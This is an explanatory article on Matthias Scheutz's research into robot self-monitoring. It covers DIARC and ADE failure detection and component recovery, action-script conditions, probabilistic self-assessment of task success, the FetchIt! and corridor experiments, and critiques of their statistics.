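# Matthias Scheutz on robot self-monitoring, failure detection and self-assessment

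## Why Scheutz wants robots to monitor themselves

Matthias Scheutz is a professor of cognitive and computer science at Tufts University, where he directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. According to his biography for the Robotics Summit, he has spent more than twenty years on DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), a software architecture that joins language, planning, perception and action in one robot. Part of that work is on robots that monitor themselves. These robots track which of their programs are running and record how each action went. They use those records to detect failures, recover from them and estimate how well they will do a task.

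In this work, introspection means a robot's access to information about its own components, goals, actions and past results. Scheutz also called it reflection in his early papers. Self-assessment is the robot's estimate of how well it will do, is doing or has done a task. A fault is an underlying defect, such as a jammed gripper, and a failure occurs when a component or action does not do what it should.

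Scheutz's earliest argument for self-monitoring, made with Kramer in the 2007 paper *Reflection and Reasoning Mechanisms for Failure Detection and Recovery*, starts from the claim that every system breaks down sooner or later, often from causes the designer can't control. A robot that talks with people needs programs for speech recognition, vision, navigation and planning. These run in parallel, often on several computers, and any of them can crash or lose the hardware it depends on. No designer can list all such problems, their causes and their cures in advance. Scheutz and Kramer concluded that designers should build general mechanisms that detect and resolve failures while the robot is working. They took this attitude to failure from the computer scientist David Patterson and his colleagues, who treated errors by people, software and hardware as unavoidable and relied on fast recovery.

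Reliability here mostly means staying in operation. Scheutz and Kramer were thinking of assistive robots and robot companions that would have to run for long periods, sometimes with nobody there to repair them. They also wanted information about breakdowns to reach the part of the robot that makes plans, so that a robot in worsening condition could seek out its operator or go in for maintenance, as DIARC could already do in 2007.

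By 2020 Scheutz was making a different argument, that people who work with a robot find it hard to judge whether it can do a task. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020), which Scheutz co-wrote, gives the example of a rescuer in a disaster zone who knows that a robot can search buildings and avoid obstacles, but not whether it can get through the rubble into one partly collapsed building. The paper argues that such judgments are especially hard for people who have never watched the robot do the task. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) goes further, calling the judgment "often difficult if not impossible" because people lack detailed information about how often the robot's actions succeed and fail.

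The robot can collect that information by keeping count. Frasca and Scheutz expected two benefits if the robot could also report what it had collected. People would give robots suitable jobs, and a robot could warn of a likely problem, propose an alternative or ask for help before it failed. Neither paper tests the starting premise on people, but it is plausible for a job that involves many actions in sequence, since an observer would need to know the success rate of each one.

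Both papers date from the years of SUCCESS, a US military research project on robot self-assessment. UMass Lowell's *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense* gives its full name, Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success, and lists its partners as Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and UMass Lowell. The grant ran for five years from 2018, and the money came from the Office of Naval Research, according to the trade magazine Assembly. The Robot Report's *Teaching robots to assess their performance* (2018) lists Scheutz among the investigators. There, Aaron Steinfeld of Carnegie Mellon describes robots as ill-equipped to predict how well they will do a task, to sense whether it is going well, or to know afterwards whether they did a good job. Scheutz's later papers use the same division into before, during and after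 a task, which Frasca and colleagues took from the Navy's call for proposals.

The partners also had to decide how to measure this, and they published a joint paper on the question, *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-authored.

### What the robot inspects

DIARC consists of components, each a running program such as speech recognition or vision. It runs on ADE, the software infrastructure that spreads the components over several computers and monitors them. One component, the registry, records which other components exist, where they run and whether they have stopped. Each component sends a periodic signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running.

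Other components can query these records. Scheutz and Kramer give the example of a robot that starts with both sonar and a laser range finder and then loses the laser. A navigation planner that queries the registry can switch to sonar and perhaps still complete the mission. In another example, the sound system breaks down. A task planner can then drop the tasks that require speech, look for other ways to do them, or email the operator.

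The registry covers the robot's programs and hardware, while the goal manager covers its actions. The goal manager is the DIARC component that accepts goals, chooses actions for them and records how each step went. It uses a library of action scripts, which are named sequences of robot actions, each stored with three kinds of condition.

Frasca and Scheutz illustrate the conditions with pouring from a cup. The pre-condition, which must be true before the action starts, is that the cup is full. The operating condition, which must stay true while the action runs, is that the robot is holding the cup. The post-condition, which should be true when the action ends, is that the cup is empty. The operating condition has to be separate from the pre-condition because the cup stops being full as soon as pouring starts, though it is not yet empty.

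Each condition lets the robot detect a different failure. If the cup is empty at first, the robot should not start. If the cup slips, the action has failed partway through. If liquid remains at the end, the robot has completed the motion without achieving the intended result.

The 2020 paper describes how the goal manager uses such scripts. A goal is a description of a desired state, such as the robot holding a cup. The goal manager searches for a script whose post-condition matches that state, or plans a sequence of actions, and enters the steps in a structure called the Action Execution Tree. It checks the pre-conditions before each step, monitors the operating conditions while the step runs, and checks the post-conditions afterwards. Some of these checks are themselves actions, such as looking to see whether the cup is in the gripper, and the tree includes them too. For every step, the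 tree stores the action's name, parameters and status, and a reason for its success or failure.

The tree stays in memory after the goal has ended. DIARC introspects largely by searching this tree, the queues of current and past goals, the scripts and a database of beliefs about the world. For self-assessment, it also calculates quantities such as the probability that a sequence of steps will succeed. Because actions and goals have explicit names and logical descriptions, DIARC can also turn an entry in the tree into a sentence. This is how the robot in the 2020 demonstration could tell a person which step it was on.

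The same explicitness limits such a robot to checking conditions that somebody has written down. Frasca and Scheutz concede this in a footnote about a robot that drives across a room with its arm in the wrong position. If the script for driving does not list a raised arm as a condition, the arm may interfere with the driving while the robot's records show no problem. A person then has to add the condition to the script. This somewhat qualifies the hope of 2007, because general mechanisms spare the designer from foreseeing every cause of failure but still require somebody to specify what counts as success.

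### Ability, permission and safety

Scheutz says little about safety when he writes about self-monitoring. It comes up once in the 2007 paper, in a parenthesis. When a component's heartbeat stops, ADE notifies the components connected to it, and each can react in its own way. If speech recognition fails, so that the robot can no longer understand commands, "the motor can be shut off for safety reasons". Scheutz and Kramer did not test this response. In their experiment they disabled speech recognition, but the robot carried on with typed commands, and they measured the time it took to finish the task.

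Shutting off the motors makes sense for the wheeled robot they used, which would simply have stopped, but it would be a poor response for a robot on two legs. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*, from September 2026, explains that a humanoid needs power to keep its balance and collapses without it, possibly onto somebody. Even moving it into a neutral standing position first can be risky if people are close by or the floor is slippery. A safety mechanism therefore has to both detect a failure and respond in a way that suits the robot's body and surroundings.

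The 2020 paper contains a second, equally brief link to safety. Before the goal manager runs a step, it checks whether the step would lead to a forbidden state. Frasca and colleagues give no example of such a state and do not demonstrate the check. It still matters because, unlike the other checks, such as the one for missing pre-conditions, it can rule out an action that the robot is able to do.

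Gordon Briggs and Scheutz illustrate the difference in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, printed in Scientific American in January 2017. An owner sends a household robot to carry olive oil from the kitchen to the dining table, then, distracted, tells it to pour while it is still in the kitchen. The robot pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. It could still record a success if its pouring script checked only that the bottle was full at the start, the grip stayed firm throughout and the bottle was empty at the end.

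Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, had already set out five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an instruction:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do this for the person asking?
5. Would doing it violate a normative principle?

Knowledge, physical capacity and timing determine whether the robot can act. Social role and norms determine whether it should. Briggs and Scheutz expressed the second part as a rule of inference:

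obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts goal φ if it is obliged to achieve φ and does not have permission to leave φ undone. Under another rule, the robot has that permission whenever φ is unsafe, meaning that φ might harm an agent, including the robot itself. Danger therefore releases the robot from its duty to obey rather than forbidding the action, and without that duty the robot never adopts the goal.

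Their demonstration put a small humanoid robot, a Nao, at the edge of a table. A person told it to walk forward. The robot had no belief about any danger yet, so the goal manager accepted the goal and started the walking script, which switches on the sonar sensors to look for hazards. The sonar found no surface ahead, so the goal manager marked the goal as failed and stored the reason, and the robot replied that it could not walk forward because there was no support. When the person repeated the order, the goal never reached the goal manager because the stored fact about missing support triggered the safety rule. The robot answered that walking was unsafe. It accepted an exception and stepped off the table only after the person promised to catch it.

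This example is the clearest connection between self-monitoring and safety in Scheutz's work. The robot used its record of why an action failed to reason about whether the action was permissible. The example also shows that ability and permission can be hard to separate in practice. The robot was able to walk, and its first refusal was a "cannot" only because whoever wrote the walking script had included a hazard check in it.

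The demonstration is thin evidence. It shows one robot with a single safety principle, and Briggs and Scheutz presented it as a proof of concept. They also acknowledged in Scientific American that a malicious person could easily have tricked the robot, because it couldn't check whether the person would keep the promise to catch it.

When Scheutz discusses safety directly elsewhere, he usually focuses on harmful orders and social norms. "Robots must be able to disobey in order to obey", he wrote in The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016). Inverse's *Tufts Roboticist Calls for Machine Morals* quotes him saying that machines need to detect the harm their actions could cause and avoid it or, failing that, refuse the instruction. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), he named as safeguards built-in norms, limits on who may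 give the robot which commands, and a patented method that runs a copy of the robot's software through simulated tests. If the copy violates the norms, the system can override the robot's intended action or shut the robot down. Self-assessment did not come up in the interview. Like the method Frasca and Scheutz published in 2022, the patented method simulates behavior before the robot acts, but it tests whether the behavior is acceptable instead of estimating whether a task will succeed.

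Some of Scheutz's partners in SUCCESS give safety as their first reason for self-assessment. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Whiting and colleagues, who worked at Brigham Young under the same Navy grant, argue that an autonomous system should identify when it will fail, is failing or has failed. Scheutz's own papers under that grant give mission success, better teamwork and trust as reasons. He could also argue from safety. For example, a robot may be allowed to carry a heavy box past a person, but rules about acceptable orders will not help if it does not detect that its grip is slipping.

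## Detecting and replacing failed software components

A robot that monitors itself must first keep its own programs running. ADE does this through a sequence of steps that Kramer and Scheutz described and tested in *ADE* (2006). Their 2007 paper kept the sequence and added logical rules for deciding where a failed component should restart.

The sequence depends on the information each component sends the registry when it starts: its name and type, preferred computers, required devices and heartbeat frequency. Another component that needs to use it requests a connection from the registry. The two then communicate directly and send heartbeats to each other as well as to the registry. Scheutz, in *A Multi-Agent System Infrastructure*, a paper on using ADE for security applications, lists the contents of a heartbeat: the component's identity, the state of its connections and a credential that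 the registry renews after every packet as a precaution on insecure networks.

When a component's heartbeat does not arrive in time, ADE presumes that the component has stopped or that the link to it has broken, but it cannot determine which from the missing heartbeat alone. Components that were using the lost one stop relying on it, try to reconnect, and can notify others. For example, an image-processing program that has lost its camera images can notify the program that controls the robot.

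Meanwhile the registry refuses new connections to the lost component and tries to restart it. It ranks the computers on its list that have the necessary devices, for instance by processor speed or current load, and tries them in order until one is available. Once the new copy is running, the components that used the old one connect to it.

The designer has to choose how long to wait before declaring a failure. A long wait delays recovery, while a short one causes false alarms when a message is slightly late. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a system that declares a heartbeat lost after 50 milliseconds but waits two seconds before declaring a sensor fault, to avoid reacting to brief disturbances.

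### Choosing a computer by rule

In the 2007 version, a reasoning component helps the registry decide where to restart components. Scheutz and Kramer wrote its rules in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. The facts come from the robot's configuration file and change as the robot runs. They include which computers exist, which devices each one has and which devices each component needs.

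One rule, "canhost", determines whether a known component can run on a known computer by checking that the computer has every device the component needs. A speech recognizer needs a microphone, so the rule excludes any computer without one. A companion rule, "canmove", makes the same check but counts only the devices that are free on the new computer.

These rules determine where a component could run, but when several components fail together, the registry also has to avoid bad combinations. If it restarts a light component on the least busy computer and then has to put a demanding one there too, both may slow down. The reasoner can instead put the light component on a busier computer and keep the least busy one for the demanding component.

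If the only microphone breaks, no computer can run speech recognition. The reasoner can then look for another component that offers the same functions to the rest of the system. In DIARC, a program that accepts typed text has the same interface as speech recognition, so it can take over and the person can type commands instead.

All of this depends on a working registry. The robot in the 2006 demonstration could recover from losing a laptop unless that laptop held its only registry, because nothing would then have been left to restart the other components. Scheutz and Kramer called this the main weakness of the demonstration. Their remedy, which the 2006 paper had described but not tested, was to run several registries that register with one another. If one stops sending heartbeats, another restarts it, and the restarted registry reconnects to the components it was responsible for.

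With this arrangement, the system fails completely only if every registry fails at once, which Scheutz and Kramer considered very unlikely. That judgment is reasonable for separate software crashes, but less so for a fault that affects all the computers together, such as a power loss. A broken network link could also lead two healthy registries to each classify the other as failed and start a second copy of it, a problem neither paper discusses.

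### What recovery costs

Both papers tested recovery on a Peoplebot, a wheeled robot, in the same imaginary mission. A person and the robot must find a spot on a remote planet from which they can transmit data to an orbiting spacecraft. Only the robot can measure the field strength, and it relies on the person's spoken commands to move.

In the 2006 experiment, Kramer and Scheutz cut the network connection of the laptop that ran speech recognition and speech production. They reported average completion times over ten runs:

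| Condition | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 75.47 | 8.0 |
| Recovery, with spare copies already running | 87.24 | 14.0 |
| Recovery, with new copies to start | 103.19 | 26.0 |
| No recovery | Never finished | – |

Recovery saved the mission but added about 12 or 28 seconds. The system spent part of this time waiting for a missing heartbeat, and the rest finding a computer and starting the programs. The times also varied more, because the robot was sometimes facing away from its destination when speech recognition returned.

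The 2007 experiment used smaller failures. Scheutz and Kramer made 15 runs in each of four conditions:

- In the baseline, nothing failed.
- They killed the speech production program, and the registry restarted it.
- They killed a registry, and the other registry restarted it.
- They killed speech recognition and simulated a broken audio device, so that a restart was impossible. The reasoner connected text input instead.

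Completion times did not differ significantly between the conditions (F(3,56) = .17, p = .91). Scheutz and Kramer concluded that ADE had detected the failures and recovered so quickly that overall performance was not affected.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A non-significant result means only that the differences were small enough to put down to chance. The true difference may be zero, or it may be too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between runs. The F value indicates that the four averages were close, with a spread of only about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. But the paper reports neither the averages nor that standard deviation, so a reader cannot work out how large a delay the experiment could have missed.

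As a rough estimate based on the 2006 figures, if the run times in 2007 had a standard deviation of 14 seconds, a comparison of two conditions with 15 runs each would have a margin of error of about 10 seconds either way. A five-second delay caused by recovery would usually have gone undetected. To show that recovery causes no important delay, Scheutz and Kramer would have had to decide beforehand how long a delay is acceptable and then show that the plausible range of delays lay below that limit.

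Scheutz and Kramer acknowledged that the result also depends on which part fails and when. An idle speech synthesizer may be back before the robot next needs it, whereas losing the whole motor system in the middle of a drive is more serious. Killing a registry was a mild test of the robot's performance, since components that have already connected do not send their messages through it. The loss of a whole laptop in 2006 was a harsher test, and the robot's performance clearly suffered.

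ADE's approach has not become standard. Most robot developers now use ROS, the Robot Operating System. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026), which checks both platforms against the car industry's requirements, reports that ROS 2, the current version of ROS, has no central fault manager or central mechanism for safety reactions. Scheutz has extended ADE into a successor called TRADE. In *The TRADE Middleware for Advanced Robotic Architectures* (2025), he argues that work on ROS 2 has concentrated on communication between programs and paid little attention to how ROS 2 connects with the robot's planning and reasoning.

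### Components that run but give wrong results

A heartbeat shows that a component is running, not that its output is right. A speech recognizer could misunderstand every command and still send its heartbeats on time, so the registry would not act. Even if the registry detected the errors, a restart might not help. *SUNSET* (2026), which presents a test system for robots that adapt their own software, notes that restarting a program typically clears faults inside it but does not fix problems with an outside cause, such as degraded camera images.

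Finding such errors requires information that the registry doesn't have. Kramer, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2007), in *Talk to me!*, had already proposed that the infrastructure and the robot's architecture exchange information so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Crossing Boundaries* (2012), applied the idea to poor performance. They observed that a component may detect that it is performing badly but be unable to fix the problem, while the infrastructure can restart or replace the component but cannot determine how well it is performing.

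They therefore put introspection at three levels. Each component monitors its own work and can change its method. At the infrastructure level, the registry monitors the computers and can move components between them. At the agent level, the goal manager tracks the progress of plans and can change or abandon goals. Every level follows the same cycle of observing, comparing the observations with expectations and adjusting.

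The levels are most useful when they share information. Krause and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drive somewhere and take a photograph. If only the goal manager is checking for faults, it won't detect a broken camera until the robot tries to use it. If the component that monitors the camera can report the fault, the goal manager can change the plan before the robot sets off.

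A component should choose methods that are likely to succeed while using few computing resources. Krause and colleagues write the probability that a method succeeds as P(s|f), where s is success and f is the conditions that affect it, such as lighting, noise or the robot's speed. The best method can change with these conditions. An accurate but slow vision program may work better than a crude, fast one while the robot is moving slowly, but worse at higher speeds because it processes too few images.

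### The corridor experiment

Krause and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to drive down a corridor and find the door marked "Research Lab". The corridor had three doors, each with a sign in the same shade of blue, and the lab was the third. The vision component had two detectors. One needed little computation and looked for a patch of the right color and size. The other needed more computation and compared detailed features of the image with stored features of the correct sign.

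Neither detector was good enough alone. With the color detector, the robot stopped at the first door because that sign was blue too. With the slow detector, it correctly ignored the first two doors but drove past the third, because the sign was in view of the side-mounted camera too briefly for the detector to recognize it.

In the third configuration, the vision component switched between the detectors under four rules:

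1. When a request to look for the sign arrives, start the costly detector.
2. If the costly detector runs for 10 seconds without finding the sign, switch to the cheap one.
3. If the cheap detector reports a possible match, switch to the costly one and ask the goal manager to pause the robot.
4. If no request has arrived for 10 seconds, turn sign detection off.

The robot began with the resource-intensive detector and switched to the lightweight one after 10 seconds. At the first door the lightweight detector reported a match, so the vision component switched back to the resource-intensive detector and requested a pause. The resource-intensive detector rejected the first sign, then rejected the second as the robot moved on. After another 10 seconds without a match, the lightweight detector took over again. It reported the third sign, the resource-intensive detector confirmed it, and the robot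 turned to the door and announced that it had arrived.

Mean processor use was .069 with the color detector, .297 with the processor-intensive detector and .177 with switching between the two. Switching thus used about 40 percent less than running the processor-intensive detector throughout, although starting that detector briefly pushed processor use above the level of the run that used it all the time. Krause and colleagues later replaced the full restart with a way to suspend and resume the detector.

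The robot's pause mattered as much as switching detectors. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the detector that used more processing power could have found the lab by itself if the robot had driven more slowly, but the trip would have taken longer and processor use would have stayed high. Switching let the robot slow down only where it had something to check.

To pause the robot, the vision component had to submit a goal to the goal manager, which had the information needed to stop this particular robot and could weigh the request against its other goals. If a more important goal needed the motors, the goal manager would reject the request and the robot might miss the sign. With this design, the vision component does not need information about the kind of robot it runs on, and a component with a narrow task cannot override the robot's priorities.

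The experiment only partly solves the problem of wrong output. The more resource-intensive detector caught the color detector's mistakes because Krause and colleagues knew in advance what those mistakes would be. The color detector often reported the wrong sign but rarely missed the right one. Had it missed the right one, the third rule would never have applied and nothing would have exposed the error. Krause and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, which they acknowledged as a limitation, and hoped that robots would eventually learn such rules from data on how each method performs under different conditions. The paper also reports only one characteristic run per configuration and no success rates, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often.

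### Planning the task and the software together

In the corridor, the vision component changed its software when a problem arose. Some current systems plan such changes in advance. *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (Rezende Silva, John and colleagues, 2026) presents PLANTA, a planner that plans the robot's actions and software changes together. Like the 2007 reasoner, it uses facts and rules about what each configuration needs. If a required component fails, a rule marks every configuration that depends on it as unusable, and the planner makes a new plan from the current situation. For example, a robot whose lamp fails can change its sensors and also change its route to avoid dark corridors.

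PLANTA also handles some of the outside causes that a restart cannot fix. In a simulated pipeline inspection, an underwater robot searches from a lower altitude when the water becomes murky. In a separate navigation test, Rezende Silva and colleagues compared PLANTA with an earlier planner that they had rebuilt. At the median, PLANTA was 3.00 times faster than the earlier planner's final step, and its peak memory use was 6.84 times smaller.

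Despite PLANTA's faster planning, a simpler controller built on a behavior tree, which checks conditions and selects responses, did better underwater when thrusters failed and visibility changed. The robot inspected an average of 49.82 meters of pipeline with the simpler controller, 43.58 meters with PLANTA and 25.90 meters with no adaptation. The simpler controller reacted in about a tenth of a second, while PLANTA took one to two seconds. When only the thrusters failed, PLANTA did worse than no adaptation, with 43.56 meters against 49.50.

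PLANTA also leaves out the time and energy needed to change configurations. The 2006 ADE experiment suggests that the time can matter, since restarting two speech programs on another laptop added almost half a minute to a task that normally took 75 seconds.

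## Estimating the chance of success before a task

A robot can fail at a task even when all its programs are running. Frasca and colleagues want robots to answer questions about their performance on a task before, during and after it. Before the task, the robot estimates whether and how it could do it, and how likely it is to succeed. During the task, it reports its progress and updates its estimates for what remains. Afterwards, it uses its records to update its success rates and, ideally, to work out why something went wrong.

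An estimate made beforehand can help the robot choose between plans. Frasca and colleagues use the example of a person trapped in a burning building. A plan with an 80 percent chance of success is better than one with a 40 percent chance, but speed may matter more. If clearing fallen beams takes two hours and knocking down a door takes 30 minutes, the door may be the better choice.

They demonstrated a simple version on a Nao robot that could dance. When the instructor asked for the probability that it could dance, the robot answered 0.9, a starting value that the researchers had entered rather than a measured success rate. It then danced once without a failure, and when the instructor asked again, it answered 0.91667. The paper does not give the update rule, but 0.91667 is 5.5 divided by 6, which fits a rule that treats the starting value as 4.5 successes in 5 attempts and adds one more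 success. Under such a rule, a failure would instead have lowered the estimate to 0.75.

If the robot has no stored probability for an action, it multiplies the probabilities of the action's steps. It assumes 0.5 for any primitive action (one with no smaller steps) that it has never tried. The dance has seven steps: raise the arms, lower them, look left, look right, look forward, then raise and lower the arms again. If all seven were unknown, the estimate would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent, even though a working Nao would very probably complete the dance. The estimate mostly reflects the number of steps, so a robot that relied on it to accept or refuse tasks would refuse almost every long task it had not tried.

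Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates ignored the surroundings, so the robot would give the same probability for picking up an object from a clear table as from a cluttered one. The estimate during the task also included steps the robot had already finished, so halfway through the dance it would still have answered 0.9. After the task, the robot could report only the new probability, not the reason for a failure.

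### Recording results under given conditions

Frasca and Scheutz developed the method further in 2022. Their robot estimates how likely a task is to succeed, which action is most likely to fail and how long the task will take.

The estimates come from records of individual actions. Each time the robot carries out an action, it records which pre-conditions held at the start, which post-conditions held at the end and how long the action took. Over many attempts this gives P(Σ | a, Π), the probability that action a achieves its success conditions Σ when its pre-conditions Π hold. For a script α made up of steps α₁ to αₙ, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

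P(Σ | α, Π) = P(Σ₁ | α₁, Π₁) × … × P(Σₙ | αₙ, Πₙ)

The expected duration of a script is the sum of the expected durations of its steps. At a branch, only the steps on the path taken count, and steps inside a loop count once per repetition.

The formula treats each step's chance of success as depending only on that step's own pre-conditions. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (2024), Thierauf, Law, Scheutz and colleagues use the same kind of product to choose between plans, but concede that this assumption of independence is sometimes wrong. A plan may include an early step because it makes a later one more likely to succeed.

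Recording only the relevant conditions keeps the amount of data manageable. A model of complete world states would need a probability for every possible change between states, and 20 yes-or-no facts produce over a million states. An action with one pre-condition and one effect needs only one probability. The robot can also use that probability in a situation it has never encountered, as long as the pre-condition holds. Frasca and Scheutz give the example of fetching a large gear in an arena from which all the small gears are missing. The script doesn't involve the small gears, so the old estimate still applies.

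This works only if the script lists every condition that matters, which was also the problem with the raised arm. Suppose a grasp succeeds 95 percent of the time in good light and 50 percent in dim light, but the script does not mention light. A robot that has practiced only in good light will then predict a 95 percent chance of success in a dim room.

### Simulating the task

To assess a whole task, the robot runs through the script in simulation. This is not a physics simulation of arms and objects. The robot keeps a list of facts that are true in the imagined world and draws the results of its actions at random from its records. One run works as follows:

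1. Check whether the pre-conditions of the script or action are true in the imagined world. If they are not, stop and report a failure.
2. For a primitive action, draw a duration and an outcome from the records for those pre-conditions. If the outcome does not meet the success conditions, count the action as failed.
3. For a script, simulate its steps in order, adding up their durations. Stop if a step fails.
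4. Update the list of facts with the outcome.
5. Return the result, the total duration, the final state and a record of the steps.

The robot repeats this many times. It takes the share of successful runs as its estimate of the chance of success, and the step at which most failed runs ended as the most likely point of failure.

Frasca and Scheutz argued that calculating these probabilities from the formula would miss failures that surface several steps later. In their example, a robot has to pick up a caddy (a tray with compartments for parts), drive to an assembly table and put the caddy down. The caddy slips as the robot grasps it. Driving does not require holding anything, so the robot drives to the table and fails only when it tries to put the caddy down. The simulation would record a failure at the last step, in a state where the robot is at the table without the caddy.

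The product formula can also underestimate the chance of success. Picking up the caddy is supposed to leave the arm raised, but no later step requires a raised arm, so the script can still succeed if the arm stays low. Suppose the robot secures the caddy 90 percent of the time and, independently, raises its arm 90 percent of the time. The formula gives the pick-up an 81 percent chance of success, although the robot could continue after 90 percent of attempts.

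The published algorithm does not quite match these examples. As written, it ends the script as soon as a step does not meet its success conditions, so the simulated robot would stop when it dropped the caddy. To find the delayed failure, the simulation would have to continue past the drop until it reached a step whose pre-conditions were not met. With early stopping, many runs would mostly give the same chance of success as the product formula.

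Frasca and Scheutz had a more practical reason for simulating tasks only when somebody asks. If the robot stored an estimate for every script, it would have to update the estimates for all the scripts that contain an action each time it gained new experience with that action. It would also have no stored estimate for a plan it had just made.

### The FetchIt! test

The test used the FetchIt! challenge, a 2019 competition for the Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. The robot has to collect two screws, two gears and two gearbox parts from tables around an arena, put them in a caddy and deliver the caddy to an inspection table. The robot is 56 centimeters across, and the tables leave it a space two meters square to move in. Frasca and Scheutz gave the robot a map and descriptions of the objects, and kept the arena well lit and free of obstacles.

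For training, the robot tried to fetch each object 25 times and then tried the full assembly 25 times. It needed to practice fetching separately because an assembly that fails early provides no experience with the later objects. Frasca and Scheutz then compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real runs, first for fetching the large gear and then for the full assembly.

For the gear-fetching task, they report that the robot accurately predicted both its success rate and its most likely failure, which was failing to pick up the gear. To compare the predicted and real completion times, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It was about 0.3 for fetching the gear and 4.9 for assembling the caddy.

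For two bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.3 means that the averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, while 4.9 means about 3.1. The real distributions may also have differed in shape, but 4.9 is a poor match, even though Frasca and Scheutz describe the two sets of assembly times as similar. They attribute the higher value to the larger number of actions, which is plausibly part of the explanation because a small consistent error in each step's duration adds up over a long task, while random errors partly cancel out.

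During the real assembly runs, the robot also failed in a way the simulation had not predicted: it could not deliver the caddy because its motion planner found no path for the arm to grasp it. Frasca and Scheutz expect more training data to make such predictions more accurate. More data would help only if it included the failure, because the simulation draws on recorded outcomes. A failure that happens once in 20 attempts has a 28 percent chance of never appearing in 25 attempts. The chance is higher for a delivery failure, since the robot practices delivery only in the assemblies that get that far.

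Fifteen runs are also too few to establish how accurate the predictions were. If the true success rate is 80 percent, the standard error of a rate measured over 15 runs is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 10 percentage points. Twelve successes in 15 runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 55 to 93 percent. The simulated rate has the same sampling error, so the difference between the two has a standard error of nearly 15 points, and an estimate wrong by that much could easily have appeared accurate.

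Frasca and Scheutz could easily have reduced the simulation's share of this error by running it thousands of times, but more simulation would not make up for limited training. An 80 percent success rate based on 25 attempts has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

A robot that gives its chance of success as a percentage should also report how much experience the percentage is based on. The questionnaire in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) includes this information. In one example, the robot estimates that it can put a can in a basket "3/5 times, or 60% of the time". The questionnaire also describes how the robot might fail and gives its record on a similar task.

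### Measuring the quality of an estimate

Norton and colleagues define proficiency as more than a probability of success. It also depends on the time available, the variations in the environment and the standard that the situation demands. They collected measures for judging a robot's self-assessment, among them:

- the correlation between how uncertain the robot's model is and how well the robot performs
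- the success rate on accepted tasks as the robot rejects more of the tasks it considers risky
- the difference between predicted and actual completion time
- the time between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself

The FetchIt! test compared success rates and completion times. It could not show whether the robot would be good at deciding which tasks to reject, because testing that would require many tasks of varying difficulty. Norton and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures have not been robustly validated in experiments, and they call the collection a starting point.

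### Checking assumptions

Cao and colleagues developed a different method called assumption-alignment tracking. A robot's algorithms work well only when certain assumptions hold, for example that the camera image is up to date or that the wheels drive straight. The designer lists these assumptions and writes a program to check each one. The designer also adds checks on progress, such as average speed, because some assumptions are easy to overlook.

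The robot uses the checks to correct its own plan:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η

The planned remaining time is how long the robot would need to finish if every assumption held. To find the scaling factor η, the robot searches its training data for moments with similar check results and looks at how much longer than planned the rest of the task took. If the plan allows 100 more seconds and a similar case took twice as long as planned, the robot predicts 200 seconds. Each similar case gives one prediction, and the estimated chance of success is the weighted share of predictions that meet the deadline.

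Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks and on a Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. In one navigation task, completion time rose with the number of violated assumptions (correlations were between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes). In that task and the block task, checks on assumptions distinguished eventual successes from failures early on, while checks on progress took longer. When the researchers degraded the simulated robot's camera image after a minute, the predicted chance of success based on assumptions fell immediately.

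The method was less reliable in conditions outside the training data. A simulated wheel fault more severe than any in training made the robot drive in circles. The robot detected the violated assumptions but kept predicting success for some time. In another test, a person moved each block just before the Sawyer robot could grasp it. The check for a changing environment malfunctioned, and the estimated chance of success based on assumptions remained too high. The checks on progress revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds.

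Cao and colleagues point out that the 2020 method of Frasca and colleagues needs prior probabilities for basic actions, while their own learns from data. The 2022 method also learns from data, which narrows the difference. Tracking assumptions lets the robot lower its estimate before any action fails, for instance when its camera becomes noisy. However, the designer has to write more code. The checking system for the navigation task took over 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for the navigation algorithms.

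### Whether 80 percent means 80 percent

The first tests of assumption tracking measured discrimination, which is how well a robot's estimates separate successes from failures. This differs from calibration. A robot is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks it gives an 80 percent chance of success, and likewise for other percentages. A robot that gave 60 percent before every success and 55 percent before every failure would discriminate perfectly, but its percentages would be misleading.

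In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten ranges and comparing the average prediction in each range with the actual frequency of success. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more predictions. For the Sawyer robot, the average gap was 24.4 percentage points. Such an estimate could still rank situations usefully, but it could mislead a person who read it as the actual chance of success.

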